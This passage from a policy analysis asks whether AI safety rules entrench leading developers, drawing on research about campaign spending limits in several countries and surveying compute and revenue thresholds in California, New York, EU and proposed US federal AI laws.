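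So far investors have not behaved as Teachout predicts. Amodei has warned about catastrophic risks for years, yet investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn, who also reports that the company plans to list its shares. Teachout could fairly reply that the liability is too weak to frighten anyone, since she wants much stronger rights for private citizens and whistleblowers to sue. But a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so once a possible disaster would cost more than the company has, the threat of an even larger one adds no deterrent. This is one reason to have safety rules that apply before any harm occurs, and Teachout does want new safety laws.

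For entrants, liability has an advantage over an audit requirement, which imposes a fixed compliance cost. Most of the cost of liability depends on the harm a company does, so a careful startup would pay for legal advice and insurance and perhaps little else. But Teachout's mechanism acts through investors, whom entrants need more than incumbents do. If strong liability made investors cautious, an established developer could continue on its own revenue while an entrant ran out of money.

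Teachout wants many enforcers because a single one is easier for an industry to capture. An industry that won over a federal agency would still face state attorneys general and private lawsuits. But having many enforcers also leads to inconsistency. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear a patchwork of state rules, and Amodei also prefers a single national standard. Fifty sets of AI rules would be harder for a startup to follow than for a company with a large legal department. General laws against fraud and negligence add less to this burden, since every business already has to obey them.

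People who favour ordinary law disagree about how strong it should be. *Law Proofing the Future* treats law as the threat to the future and argues that judges should develop old principles case by case. Teachout wants legislators to strengthen liability and consumer protection as well. Under the judge-led approach, an entrant would face few new costs but could also expect little help against a dominant developer.

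Antitrust law is the part of ordinary law most directly concerned with incumbents. In ProMarket, Skrmetti and Frazier warn that American regulators are being as passive about AI acquisitions as they were when a few social media companies bought up their young competitors. Jonathan Skrmetti is Tennessee's attorney general, one of the state enforcers on whom Teachout would rely. Buying an entrant removes it from the market even if no safety rule ever applied to it. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* recommends setting clear prohibitions in advance instead of relying only on lawsuits after the damage. It raises the possibility of barring chip designers from investing in AI developers, which would loosen the ties between large companies but could also deprive startups of a source of capital.

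Opponents of the antitrust exemption can still support cooperation on safety. Teachout says that companies can share safety information without colluding. Hanley and Rao intend their structured safety talks as a stopgap until Washington shows "real leadership". Noah's objection to rules designed by the leading companies leaves open whether existing law or a new statute should replace those rules.

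### The case for a new agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, think the problem arose from stretching old laws. They borrow the idea of technical debt, the hasty shortcuts in software that make every later change harder. Governments take on "regulatory debt" when they handle a new technology with laws written for other industries. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which govern sales abroad, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. The administration lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

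The episode gives reason to doubt that existing law treats companies evenly. A company with contacts in the White House can negotiate its way out of an improvised restriction, while an entrant without them might wait much longer. A statute with published criteria would make such contacts less valuable.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety tests and transparency, protect data and encourage competition. They accept that rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary now, but call them "wholly incomplete", because the same companies depend on cloud computing, search engines and app stores that Congress never regulated. An entrant exempt from a safety law may still have to rent computing from one competitor and reach customers through another.

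They are also wary of letting the industry regulate itself. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, and Amodei supports it too. But FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission and enforces laws that Congress passed, so a version for AI would need a government agency above it and laws to enforce. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that even a national regulator was a flawed idea. The largest technology companies evidently don't all expect a regulator to protect them, although a company behind the leaders may expect it to protect its rivals.

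Teachout partly agrees with the two advocates of an agency. She accepts that expert agencies can help if state enforcers and private lawsuits back them up, and an agency need not replace either. They disagree about whether a new agency would be more vulnerable to industry influence than existing institutions are.

### Where the views part

Five questions divide the critics of safety rules, the supporters of size-based rules and the defenders of ordinary law:

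1. How much does a cap touch a head start? Amodei expects a pace limit on the best models to let others catch up. Critics expect the leaders' customers, data and existing models to matter more once nobody can outspend them.
2. Whom do the thresholds catch? Size-based rules spare entrants only if the line stays well above them as costs fall and companies grow.
3. How large are compliance costs? The answer depends on what a rule requires and on how much of the cost is fixed.
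4. Does approval become a gate? Disclosure leaves a developer free to release its model. A power to block releases does not, and a long queue might be enough to sink a company that is living on its investors' money.
5. Who writes the rules? Anthropic cites the exemptions it asked for as evidence of good faith. Noah, Teachout, and Hanley and Rao would give the leading companies much less say, and Sacks would have fewer rules for anyone to write.

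## Why a spending limit can help either side

Critics who say that spending limits protect incumbents rely mainly on Gary Jacobson's finding that challengers' spending affects votes far more than incumbents' spending does. In *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (1978), Jacobson compared spending and votes in the House and Senate races of 1972 and 1974. Voter surveys from the same years supported the critics' explanation that campaign money buys a challenger the recognition an incumbent already has.

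If extra spending wins an incumbent almost no votes, limiting it does the incumbent almost no harm. Jacobson (1990), in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections*, concluded that any ceiling low enough to matter would make incumbents harder to defeat.

That conclusion depends on how much money each side loses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a limit takes $200,000 from an incumbent and $50,000 from a challenger. The challenger gains unless a dollar wins the challenger more than four times as many votes as it wins the incumbent. Jacobson's estimates imply that incumbents gain so few votes from spending that this limit would hurt the challenger. If incumbents actually gain more votes from spending than he estimated, the same limit could help the challenger.

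### Incumbents spend more when they are in trouble

It is hard to measure how many votes incumbents gain from spending. A popular incumbent with a weak opponent spends little and wins easily, while an unpopular one with a strong opponent spends heavily and may still lose. Comparing the two makes the money look useless, even if it saved the second incumbent several points. In the raw House data, incumbents who spent more got fewer votes. For challengers, the same kind of comparison overstates the effect of spending, because donors prefer challengers who look likely to do well, and those challengers would have won some of their extra votes without the money.

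Jacobson knew about both problems. In 1988 the political scientists Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno tried to solve the first by predicting House incumbents' 1978 spending partly from what they had spent in 1976. They reasoned that some politicians habitually raise and spend a lot, however serious the threat to their seats, and that they could use this habitual spending to measure how money affects votes. They estimated that a dollar won about as many votes for an incumbent as for a challenger.

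Jacobson reran their method on five elections between 1976 and 1986 and found that incumbent and challenger spending had roughly equal effects in only one, 1978. Even then, once the model allowed for diminishing returns, a challenger's spending had about twice the effect of an incumbent's at any given level. Jacobson also objected that an incumbent's 1976 spending partly reflected the strength of that year's opponent, so it did not measure habit alone.

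Even if challengers' spending had twice the effect of incumbents', some limits would still help challengers. In a hypothetical race, the incumbent would spend $300,000 and the challenger $100,000. Jacobson's rerun for 1978 implies that a $100,000 limit would raise the challenger's share of the vote by about 2.4 points and a $50,000 limit would raise it by about 1 point, while a $10,000 limit would lower it by about 2 points. Jacobson thought the simpler estimates, in which incumbents' spending does almost nothing, were closer to the truth. Under those estimates, the $50,000 limit would lower the challenger's share by about 2 points.

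Jacobson's new evidence was a 1986 poll in which ABC News and the *Washington Post* interviewed the same 3,808 voters in September and again in the last two weeks of the campaign. The voters lived in 38 districts where a challenger faced an incumbent. As a challenger's spending rose from nothing to $900,000, the chance that a voter who had not backed the challenger would switch to them rose from 4 to 16 per cent. The incumbent's spending made no perceptible difference. Following the same voters removes some of the bias, because the September interviews already capture a challenger's early popularity. But an incumbent who saw support slipping in October would still have spent more, which could again hide the effect of the money.

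In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, the economist Steven Levitt (1994) studied House races in which the same two candidates ran against each other more than once, and compared the change in their spending with the change in their votes. This cancels out anything constant about the candidates or the district, such as a talent for campaigning that attracts both donors and voters. Levitt estimated that challengers' spending had roughly a tenth of the effect earlier studies had found, and that spending by either candidate had very little effect.

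If Levitt is right, a spending limit can do little to protect or unseat incumbents. But his estimate comes from rematches, in which the challenger is no longer unknown, so spending may buy less recognition than in a first campaign. His method also cannot account for things that change between the two races, such as a scandal that brings the challenger both donations and votes.

Alan Gerber's 1998 study of Senate elections gave more support to limits. Gerber used differences in spending that came from how easily candidates could raise money, for example because of personal wealth, rather than from how close the race was. Measured this way, an extra dollar had roughly the same effect for incumbents and challengers. In an average Senate race, the incumbent's spending advantage raised the incumbent's vote share by 6 per cent, and Gerber concluded that caps might improve challengers' chances.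 The method is valid only if wealth affects votes solely through spending, but a rich candidate may also be better known or better connected before the campaign starts.

Diminishing returns could reconcile some of these findings. *How Money Drives US Congressional Elections* quotes and criticises a summary of recent research, according to which money works equally well for all candidates but each extra dollar buys less. On this view, a challenger's next dollar usually does more than an incumbent's, because challengers usually spend less. Returns might also differ by office. *Campaign Spending, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Campaign Finance Restrictions in Judicial Elections* (2011) studied state high court races from 1990 to 2004. It found that returns fell more slowly for challengers than for incumbents, and inferred that spending restrictions hurt challengers more.

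### What contest models predict

Economists have also modelled the question as a contest in which both sides pay and only one wins. Their results differ mainly because the models give the incumbent different advantages.

In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998), two lobbyists compete for a prize such as a government contract, and whoever spends more gets it. Neither has a head start. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one lobbyist and 60 to the other. Without a cap, the first wins 70 per cent of the time. The second often gives up because the first can always afford to outbid, and together they spend 48 on average. With a cap of 29, the first can no longer outbid the second, so both spend the maximum, each has an even chance of winning, and total spending rises to 58. A looser cap, between 30 and 60, leaves the first lobbyist's chance of winning at 70 per cent.

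The result holds only if nobody can exceed the cap. Che and Gale (2006), replying to a comment on their paper, report the commenters' finding that a cap has no effect if a lobbyist can go slightly over it for a slightly higher cost. Real campaigns may be closer to this case, since they can often pass money through parties and allied groups.

Meirowitz (2008), in *Electoral Contests, Incumbency Advantages, and Campaign Finance*, applied this kind of model to elections. In it, candidates can differ in how cheaply they raise money and in how much voters favor them at the start. Meirowitz concluded that a small difference in fundraising costs, but not a difference in voters' preferences, could explain why incumbents usually win. A cap could raise or lower the weaker candidate's chances, but a very tight cap ensured that the stronger candidate won. Most of the analysis of caps assumed that voters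 had no initial preference.

*Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits* (Pastine and Pastine, 2012) adds that preference back to the model. The incumbent may have an advantage or disadvantage in each of three areas: initial standing with voters, ease of fundraising, and votes won per dollar. Each candidate's score is spending multiplied by its effectiveness, and the incumbent's score also includes the initial advantage or disadvantage with voters. The candidate with the higher score wins.

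If the challenger's money is no more effective than the incumbent's, a binding limit always helps an incumbent who has any head start, however much better the incumbent is at raising money. Suppose the limit is 50 and the head start is worth 10. The challenger cannot score more than 50, so the incumbent can be sure of winning by spending just over 40, which is below the limit.

The result changes if the challenger's money is more effective, for example if each unit counts for 1.5 while the incumbent's head start stays at 10. At a limit of 50, the challenger can score 75 and the incumbent only 60, so the limit holds back the incumbent. At a limit of 15, the challenger can score 22.5 and the incumbent 25, so the incumbent has the advantage again. The advantage switches at a limit of 20. Below a limit of about 7, the challenger cannot win even if the incumbent spends nothing.

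Pastine and Pastine therefore find that a limit helps the challenger only when the challenger's money is more effective, the head start is mild, and the limit is moderate. Jacobson had argued that limits hurt challengers because their money has a greater effect, but in this model a limit cannot help them unless their money has that greater effect.

Their model also predicts that under a moderate limit the challenger will win more than half the time. They doubt this prediction when the challenger's spending is more effective because it makes the challenger known, since that advantage should fade once voters know both candidates equally well. They suggest that the effect of a limit will vary between countries. The same kind of limit might protect incumbents in the United States, where senators are very well known, but help challengers in Canada, where members of parliament are less prominent.

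The limit in these models protects whichever candidate voters prefer at the start. Pastine and Pastine (2009), in a comment on Meirowitz's paper, point out that a limit would hurt an incumbent caught in a scandal, who could no longer use superior fundraising to recover.

### An example with numbers

In real elections the higher spender does not win for certain. A simpler illustration, with invented numbers, treats spending as something that improves the odds. Let *c* be the challenger's spending, *i* the incumbent's spending and *h* the head start, measured in the same units as money. The challenger's chance of winning is

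c / (c + i + h).

Suppose the head start is worth 40. Without a limit, the challenger would spend 60 and the incumbent 100. With a limit, each side spends that amount or the limit, whichever is lower.

| Limit | Challenger spends | Incumbent spends | Challenger's chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 100 | 30% |
| 80 | 60 | 80 | 33% |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 37.5% |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 17% |

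As the limit falls from 100 to 60, only the incumbent has to cut spending, so the challenger's chance rises. Below 60 both have to cut by the same amount, but the incumbent's head start stays at 40 and makes up a growing share of the total, so the challenger's chance falls. At a limit of 30 it is back to 30 per cent, the same as with no limit, and any tighter limit helps the incumbent.

The challenger has the same chance with or without a limit when the limit is *ch* / (*i* − *c* + *h*), which here is 2,400 / 80, or 30. This break-even limit depends on how much the challenger can raise. A challenger who could raise only 20 would gain from any binding limit above about 7. A challenger who could raise 90 would have a 39 per cent chance without a limit and a 37.5 per cent chance with a limit of 60. The same law can therefore help a poorly funded challenger in one district and hurt a well-funded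 one in another. If the challenger can raise as much as the incumbent, every binding limit hurts the challenger.

In this formula, how effective the challenger's money is relative to the incumbent's does not affect which limits help the challenger. Doubling the value of every challenger dollar raises the challenger's chance at every limit, but the break-even point stays at 30. The Pastines reach a different conclusion because in their main model the candidate with the higher score always wins. In a version where spending only shifts the odds, they too find that a loose limit can help a challenger if the incumbent raises money more easily and has a small head start, while a ban on spending guarantees the incumbent's victory.

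The most important assumption is that the head start adds to the incumbent's spending. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017) uses a model in which a candidate's appeal multiplies the effect of spending instead. If each unit the incumbent spends counts as 1.4, the challenger again has a 30 per cent chance with no limit. A limit of 60 raises that to about 42 per cent, and it stays there at limits of 30 or 10 because both sides' spending falls in proportion. In this model, a tighter limit never reduces the challenger's chance. The distinction would matter for a compute cap too, since a leading developer's better training methods multiply the value of each FLOP, while its existing customers are a fixed addition, like the 40 in the earlier example.

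The example also assumes that the challenger runs regardless of the limit. In Avis and colleagues' model, a lower limit makes competing cheaper, so more candidates enter. In Brazil's mayoral elections, they found that tighter limits increased the number of candidates and also made incumbents less likely to win re-election.

The example holds the head start fixed, although past campaigns may have created part of it. Erikson and Palfrey found in *Campaign Spending and Incumbency* (1998) that new spending helps incumbents less the longer they have been in office, but that its effects accumulate into a long-term advantage. A limit that stayed in force for several elections might therefore reduce the head start. If the head start in the example fell from 40 to 20, the challenger's chance under a limit of 30 would rise from 30 to 37.5 per cent.

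## What limits have done in real elections

In theory, a spending limit can help the challenger at one level and the incumbent at another, so its actual effect has to be measured from election results. Fair comparisons are rare because most countries apply the same rule everywhere at once. In Brazil, Britain, Canada and France, the limit has varied from place to place, so researchers can compare similar contests under different limits. Tighter limits hurt incumbents in Brazil, Britain and Canada, but limits on their own had no clear effect in France.

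### Brazil: mayors on either side of a line

Brazil first limited total campaign spending in 2015. That year, after a corruption investigation centred on the oil company Petrobras, the Supreme Court banned corporate donations and Congress capped what candidates for mayor could spend. The cap in each municipality was the higher of R$100,000 (about $30,000) and 70 per cent of the most that any candidate there had spent in the previous election, in 2012.

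Avis and colleagues used a quirk of this rule to measure its effect. Their design has four steps.

1. The two parts of the rule meet at R$142,857, because 70 per cent of that is R$100,000. Municipalities where the top spender in 2012 had spent less got the flat cap, and the rest got the 70 per cent cap.
2. The law adjusted the two caps for different periods of inflation. The flat cap rose by 8 per cent, for inflation since the law passed, and the 70 per cent cap rose by 34 per cent, for inflation since 2012. At the line, the cap therefore jumped from about R$108,000 to about R$134,000.
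3. Nobody in 2012 could have known that the top spender's bill would determine the next election's cap, so municipalities just below and just above the line should be alike. Avis and colleagues checked 18 characteristics, such as income per head and illiteracy. Only population jumped at the line, and they adjusted for it.
4. Any sudden difference at the line in the 2016 results should then be the effect of a cap about a quarter higher.

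The lower cap brought in more candidates. Races just below the line had 0.26 more candidates on average, an increase of about 9 per cent, and some of the newcomers won a meaningful share of the vote. Candidates under the higher cap were wealthier, with average declared assets 40 per cent higher, and about three quarters of the extra money they raised was their own.

Under the higher cap, mayors eligible for another term won re-election about 11 percentage points more often, from a baseline of 23 per cent. Among mayors who stood again, the difference was 16 points, from a baseline of 38 per cent. The spending records suggest this was because the lower cap mainly held back incumbents. Incumbents spent about R$10,300 more under the higher cap, while all their challengers together spent only R$1,100 more, an amount too small to distinguish from zero.

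A later draft, from December 2017, estimates how much of the effect came from new candidates. Avis and colleagues simulated a cut in the cap from R$100,000 to R$50,000 and found that the average incumbent lost 6 points of the vote, or 3 points if no new candidates could enter. At R$25,000 the loss was 14 points, and more than half of it came from new entry. These simulated caps are far below any that Brazil tried. The contest model also assumes that an incumbent's appeal multiplies the effect of spending, so the simulations could not have shown a cap low enough to protect the incumbent, even if one exists.

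Turnout and the share of blank or invalid ballots were the same on both sides of the line, so the results don't support the worry that less campaigning leaves voters less informed. Small parties' share of the candidates was no larger under the stricter limits. Mayors were about as likely to stand again, though this estimate is imprecise. Avis and colleagues add in the version published in 2022 that stricter limits brought no significant short-run improvement in education or health.

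This is the cleanest evidence on spending limits, but it comes from one election and compares a cap of R$108,000 with one of R$134,000, not a cap with no cap. In most municipalities the candidates did not reach the limit. Brazilian mayors are also unusually easy to beat, since those who stood again in 2016 won in only 48 per cent of municipalities. The limit was hard to get around because it counted what a party spent on a candidate's behalf, and a candidate who broke it faced a fine of five to ten times the excess and eight years' exclusion from office.

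### Britain: a century of changing formulas

Britain has limited candidates' spending since 1883, when the two main parties responded to the corrupt and expensive election of 1880. Candidates had to send in receipts, and Parliament kept the reports. *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?* (Fouirnaies, 2016) uses those reports to record the spending of more than 58,000 candidates for the House of Commons between 1885 and 2010.

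The limit is a fixed sum plus an amount for each voter, which is higher in rural constituencies (counties) than in urban ones (boroughs). From 2011 to 2019 the fixed sum was £8,700, and the amount per voter was 6p in a borough and 9p in a county. The limit for a constituency of 70,000 voters was £12,900 in a borough and £15,000 in a county.

Parliament has changed the formula many times, sometimes treating counties and boroughs differently. In 1918 the average limit fell by about £107,000 in counties and £25,000 in boroughs, in today's money. Fouirnaies compared how contests changed in counties and boroughs after such reforms, allowed for the number of voters, and treated the remaining difference as the effect of the limit. Anything that affected all constituencies equally, such as a national swing, cancels out.

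He reports his results for a £100,000 increase in the limit, more than twice the average limit of £38,000 in his data. Scaled down, his estimates imply that raising the limit by £10,000 increased average spending by about £4,300, reduced the number of candidates by 0.04 and raised the incumbent's share of the vote by about 1.5 points. The effect on the number of candidates is small, but it is similar across his methods.

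The 1.5-point figure overstates how far looser limits entrench incumbents, though. A looser limit may help stronger candidates win the seat, and they would do well as incumbents anyway. To separate these effects, Fouirnaies compared the same candidates before and after they held the seat. Holding it added 2.5 points to their share of the vote on average, and this advantage grew by only 0.2 points for each £10,000 added to the limit.

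*How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?*, the published version, covers elections up to 2019 and reports further checks in its appendix. In three of them, the gain in the incumbent's vote share is about 0.8 points per £10,000, half the earlier figure. When constituencies are compared only with others in the same region, the gain is 0.35 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The growth in the advantage from holding the seat also disappears after adjusting for how competitive the constituency was at the previous election. The finding that looser limits mean fewer candidates holds in all of these checks, so the British evidence is stronger on entry than on incumbency.

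The design assumes that no other change affected contests in counties more than those in boroughs. MPs justified the larger cuts in counties by citing better rural transport, which could have made those contests more competitive by itself. A partisan motive is less likely, because Liberals, Conservatives and Labour each introduced one of the three main reforms.

The limits did not affect the parties equally. For every extra pound the law allowed, Conservative and Liberal candidates spent about 70p more and Labour candidates about 30p more. Raising the limit by £10,000 lowered a Labour candidate's vote share by about one percentage point. A cap helps the side that raises less money, which is sometimes the incumbent's.

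British limits also restrain campaigns less than they used to. A column from CEPR, a network of economists, reports that candidates spent on average 75 per cent of the legal maximum between 1885 and 1911 but about a third in recent elections. The law counts only what a candidate spends once the election has begun. A national party can campaign heavily in a constituency without using up the local candidate's limit, as long as its material does not name the candidate.

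### Canada: limits that mostly reach incumbents

Canada sets each district's limit by a formula based on its number of voters and population density. *Campaign spending limits, incumbent spending, and election outcomes* (Milligan and Rekkas, 2008) found that the limits mostly held back incumbents. Districts with higher limits had fewer candidates, lower turnout and less close races. The press summary, *Campaign spending affects electoral outcomes* (2009), calls spending limits good for democracy.

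The Canadian data come from only two elections, in 1997 and 2000, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the limit from the effects of the factors that determine it. A sparsely populated district might attract fewer candidates whatever its limit was. But the Canadian results match the British and Brazilian ones on how close races are and how many candidates enter, and the three studies have different weaknesses, so the same mistake is unlikely to explain all three results. The studies differ on turnout, which did not change in Brazil.

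### France: limits with public money

In France, spending limits and public refunds apply to the same local districts, so comparing districts with and without the rules measures the combined effect of both. A 1990 law capped spending in districts with more than 9,000 inhabitants. A 1995 law cut those caps by 30 per cent and introduced the refund. Candidates in these districts who win more than 5 per cent of the vote can get back their own spending, up to half the limit. Smaller districts have neither a limit nor a refund.

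Broberg, Pons and Tricaud (2022), in *The Impact of Campaign Finance Rules on Candidate Selection and Electoral Outcomes*, compared districts just above and just below 9,000 inhabitants in two kinds of election. Departmental elections choose one councillor per district, and municipal elections choose a whole town council from competing lists.

In departmental elections from 1998 to 2011, the rules lowered the incumbent's chance of re-election by 14.5 percentage points, from 68 per cent. The runner-up from the previous election was 5.2 points more likely to win, from a base of less than 2 per cent, and candidates who had not stood last time were 9.2 points more likely to win. The total number of candidates did not change.

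The rules made incumbents 7.4 percentage points less likely to run. The effect came from incumbents who belonged to a party, which suggests that parties persuaded likely losers to withdraw. Because the rules changed who ran, Broberg and colleagues could only estimate a range for the effect on incumbents who did run. The estimated fall in these incumbents' chance of winning is between 10.5 and 18.9 percentage points, and only the larger figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

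The departmental elections of 1992 and 1994 help separate the effects of limits from those of refunds, because by then the larger districts had a limit but no refund. Incumbents were not significantly less likely to win in those districts. The only nearly significant effect was that the previous runner-up won slightly less often. Critics of limits would predict this, but one weak result among many could be chance.

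Spending records show that after 1995 many candidates, especially challengers and newcomers, contributed exactly half the limit from their own money, which was the most they could have refunded. Few candidates came near the full limit before or after the reform. Left-wing candidates, who had less money of their own, gained the most. Before the refund, they spent 17 per cent of the limit on average, against 33 per cent for right-wing candidates. Afterwards, the averages were 40 and 44 per cent. The rules made a left-wing victory 8.5 percentage points more likely.

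Broberg and colleagues conclude that the refund, not the limit, weakened incumbents. That is probably right for France, but it doesn't show that limits have no effect in general. A limit restrains almost nobody when candidates spend only a fifth or a third of what the law allows. The 1995 law also tightened the limits when it introduced the refund, so the two may have worked together.

In municipal elections the same rules had no detectable effect. A mayoral candidate in a town of 9,000 can share the costs with 26 others on the list, who can also knock on doors. Municipal campaigns already spent nearly three times as much per inhabitant as departmental ones, and in *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes* (2022), another version of the paper, Broberg and colleagues give diminishing returns to money as one reason for the result. Municipal candidates also had more private donations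 to begin with, so the refund did less to equalise them.

American evidence on public money is weaker. Some states give candidates public funds if they accept a spending limit. Two earlier studies that Broberg and colleagues cite found more competitive races and a smaller incumbency advantage where candidates took the money, but those candidates may differ from the ones who refused it in ways that affect their results.

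### Contribution limits in the United States

A contribution limit does not cap a candidate's total spending, but the candidate needs more donors to reach the same total. Bradley Smith objects that unknown challengers need a few large cheques. A supporter of limits would reply that incumbents receive most large cheques.

States adopted contribution limits at different times, so researchers can compare elections in the same state before and after. *Competition policy for elections* (Stratmann and Aparicio-Castillo, 2006) makes this comparison using about 36,000 state assembly races that included an incumbent, in 45 states from 1980 to 2001. During that time the number of states limiting individual donations rose from 22 to 34.

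A limit on individual donations narrowed the incumbent's margin of victory by about 4.4 points, which in a two-candidate race is a loss of about 2.2 points of the vote. Among states with limits, tighter limits meant closer races, and in one estimate cutting the limit from $3,000 to $2,000 narrowed the margin by 4 points. There was also some evidence that tighter limits brought in more candidates.

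Few incumbents lost because of the limits. In this sample more than 95 per cent of incumbents won, with 78 per cent of the vote on average, and about a third had no opponent. The average limit was $3,200, and Stratmann and Aparicio-Castillo estimated that about 5 per cent of the winning incumbents would have lost if limits had been $2,000 lower. They also tested directly whether a limit on individual donations made incumbents more likely to lose, and the effect was not statistically significant.

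The margin was also about 6 points narrower for legislators who won their seats after a limit became law, but only 3.5 points narrower for those already in the assembly when it passed. Stratmann and Aparicio-Castillo attribute this difference to name recognition, which the longer-serving legislators had built up when donations were unlimited and could maintain cheaply afterwards. Another possible explanation is that legislators choose the kind of limit that will hurt them least. The study found some evidence for this, since Democratic legislators favoured tight limits when they were in the minority or had a slim majority, and looser ones once they held more than about 55 per cent of the seats.

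The difference between the two groups is less certain than the overall effect. It almost vanished when Stratmann and Aparicio-Castillo controlled for each incumbent's previous margin of victory. But that adjustment may remove part of the effect they were looking for, because a large previous margin comes partly from a reputation built before the limit.

Other evidence supports the critics. *Campaign Spending, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Campaign Finance Restrictions in Judicial Elections*, the study of state high court races, concludes from its finding on diminishing returns that contribution limits make races less competitive, because they reduce what candidates can spend. This inference has the same weakness as Gary Jacobson's estimates, since donors give more to candidates with better prospects. Stratmann and Aparicio-Castillo avoid the problem by comparing election results directly,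 but they have to assume that states did not adopt limits because their elections were already changing.

The two results could also both be right. Judicial candidates usually campaign across a whole state, often with little public attention, so a challenger may need more money to become known than one running in a small assembly district.

### When a limit is too low: *Randall v. Sorrell*

*Randall v. Sorrell* (2006) is the main American court decision on whether a contribution limit can be low enough to protect incumbents. Vermont's 1997 law limited what a donor could give a candidate over a two-year election cycle to $400 for governor, $300 for state senate, and $200 for state house. The same limits applied to political parties.

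The Supreme Court struck down Vermont's contribution and spending limits. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in the lead opinion that the Constitution allows contribution limits, but that very low ones can stop challengers from campaigning effectively, making officeholders less accountable. Vermont's were the lowest in the country. Breyer relied partly on expert evidence that they would have cut the campaign income of Republican challengers in competitive 1998 races by 18 to 53 per cent. He also objected that the law did not adjust the limits for inflation, counted some volunteers' expenses as contributions, and left parties little room to help their candidates.

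This evidence covered only lost income, and the judges had no estimate of how the limits would have changed election results. The limits would have reduced incumbents' income too. So the case doesn't contradict Stratmann and Aparicio-Castillo, whose study covered limits that averaged many times Vermont's. A limit of $3,000 may make races closer while a limit of $200 leaves a challenger unable to run a campaign.

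Vermont tried to offset incumbents' head start by capping their spending at 85 per cent of the normal limit in statewide races and 90 per cent in legislative ones. The Court struck down the spending limits on free-speech grounds, so the lower caps for incumbents were never properly tested.

### Why the results differ, and how far they travel

The studies fit together once one asks whom each limit actually held back.

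| Elections | What differed | Whom the limit held back | Effect on incumbents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil, mayors, 2016 | Lower or higher cap | Mostly incumbents | Won less often under the lower cap |
| Britain, House of Commons, 1885–2010 | Larger or smaller cuts in the cap | Many candidates at first, few recently | Smaller vote share under tighter caps, though some checks find no effect |
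| Canada, federal, 1997 and 2000 | Lower or higher cap | Mostly incumbents | Closer races under lower caps |
| France, departmental, 1992 and 1994 | Cap or no cap | Almost nobody | No clear effect |
| France, departmental, 1998–2011 | Cap with refund, or neither | Few candidates | Won much less often with the refund |

None of these spending limits clearly entrenched incumbents, which is strong evidence against the claim that spending limits always do so. It is much weaker evidence about very tight limits. In Brazil, the biggest spender in a municipality just below the cutoff spent about R$85,000 on average under a cap of R$108,000, so most challengers could have spent more. The name recognition argument is about caps too low for challengers to introduce themselves to voters, and governments that wanted to limit an arms race had no reason to set a cap that low.

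Voters in these countries could also learn about challengers without much paid advertising. Brazil gives mayoral candidates free time on television and radio, though candidates whose parties have more seats in Congress get more of it. France prohibits television and radio advertising, so no candidate can buy recognition that way. The same cap might harm a challenger more in an American Senate race, where airtime is expensive.

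Some of the evidence carries over to limits on AI development. Spending caps have helped challengers when they held back incumbents first, as the Brazilian cap held back mayors. The leading AI developers spend far more than anyone else, so a compute cap set near the frontier would hold them back first.

But much of the effect in Brazil came from new candidates, who could join a race for at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. A compute cap at the present frontier would save AI entrants from matching a larger training run, but reaching the cap would still be far more expensive than running for mayor. The French refund worked by giving money to candidates who had little, which supports pairing any cap with public support for entrants.

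Today's leading developers also resemble the American legislators who were already in office when their states adopted contribution limits, because they would keep their models and customers after a cap took effect. If the weaker effect on those legislators came from the reputations they had already built, a cap adopted now would leave today's leaders more secure than companies that become leaders under it.

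## Which developers the compute and revenue thresholds cover

Campaign spending limits hurt incumbents in the countries where the limits constrained them, and the effect of an AI safety law likewise depends on which developers it covers. Most of these laws define their scope by training compute, a rough guide to how capable and therefore how dangerous a model could be, and by revenue or spending, a rough guide to what the developer can afford.

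### The laws and the federal proposals

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model of that size. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the developer must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Only a "large" developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

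The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered only models that had cost at least $100 million in compute, along with smaller models derived from them. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definitions but also requires independent audits. CSIS found that New York and California had each considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea before their bills became law.

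The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold ten times lower and has no revenue test. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, for example because many businesses use it. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

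Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It uses California's compute and revenue thresholds. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the act would also require large developers to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department and would override state laws on AI development for three years.

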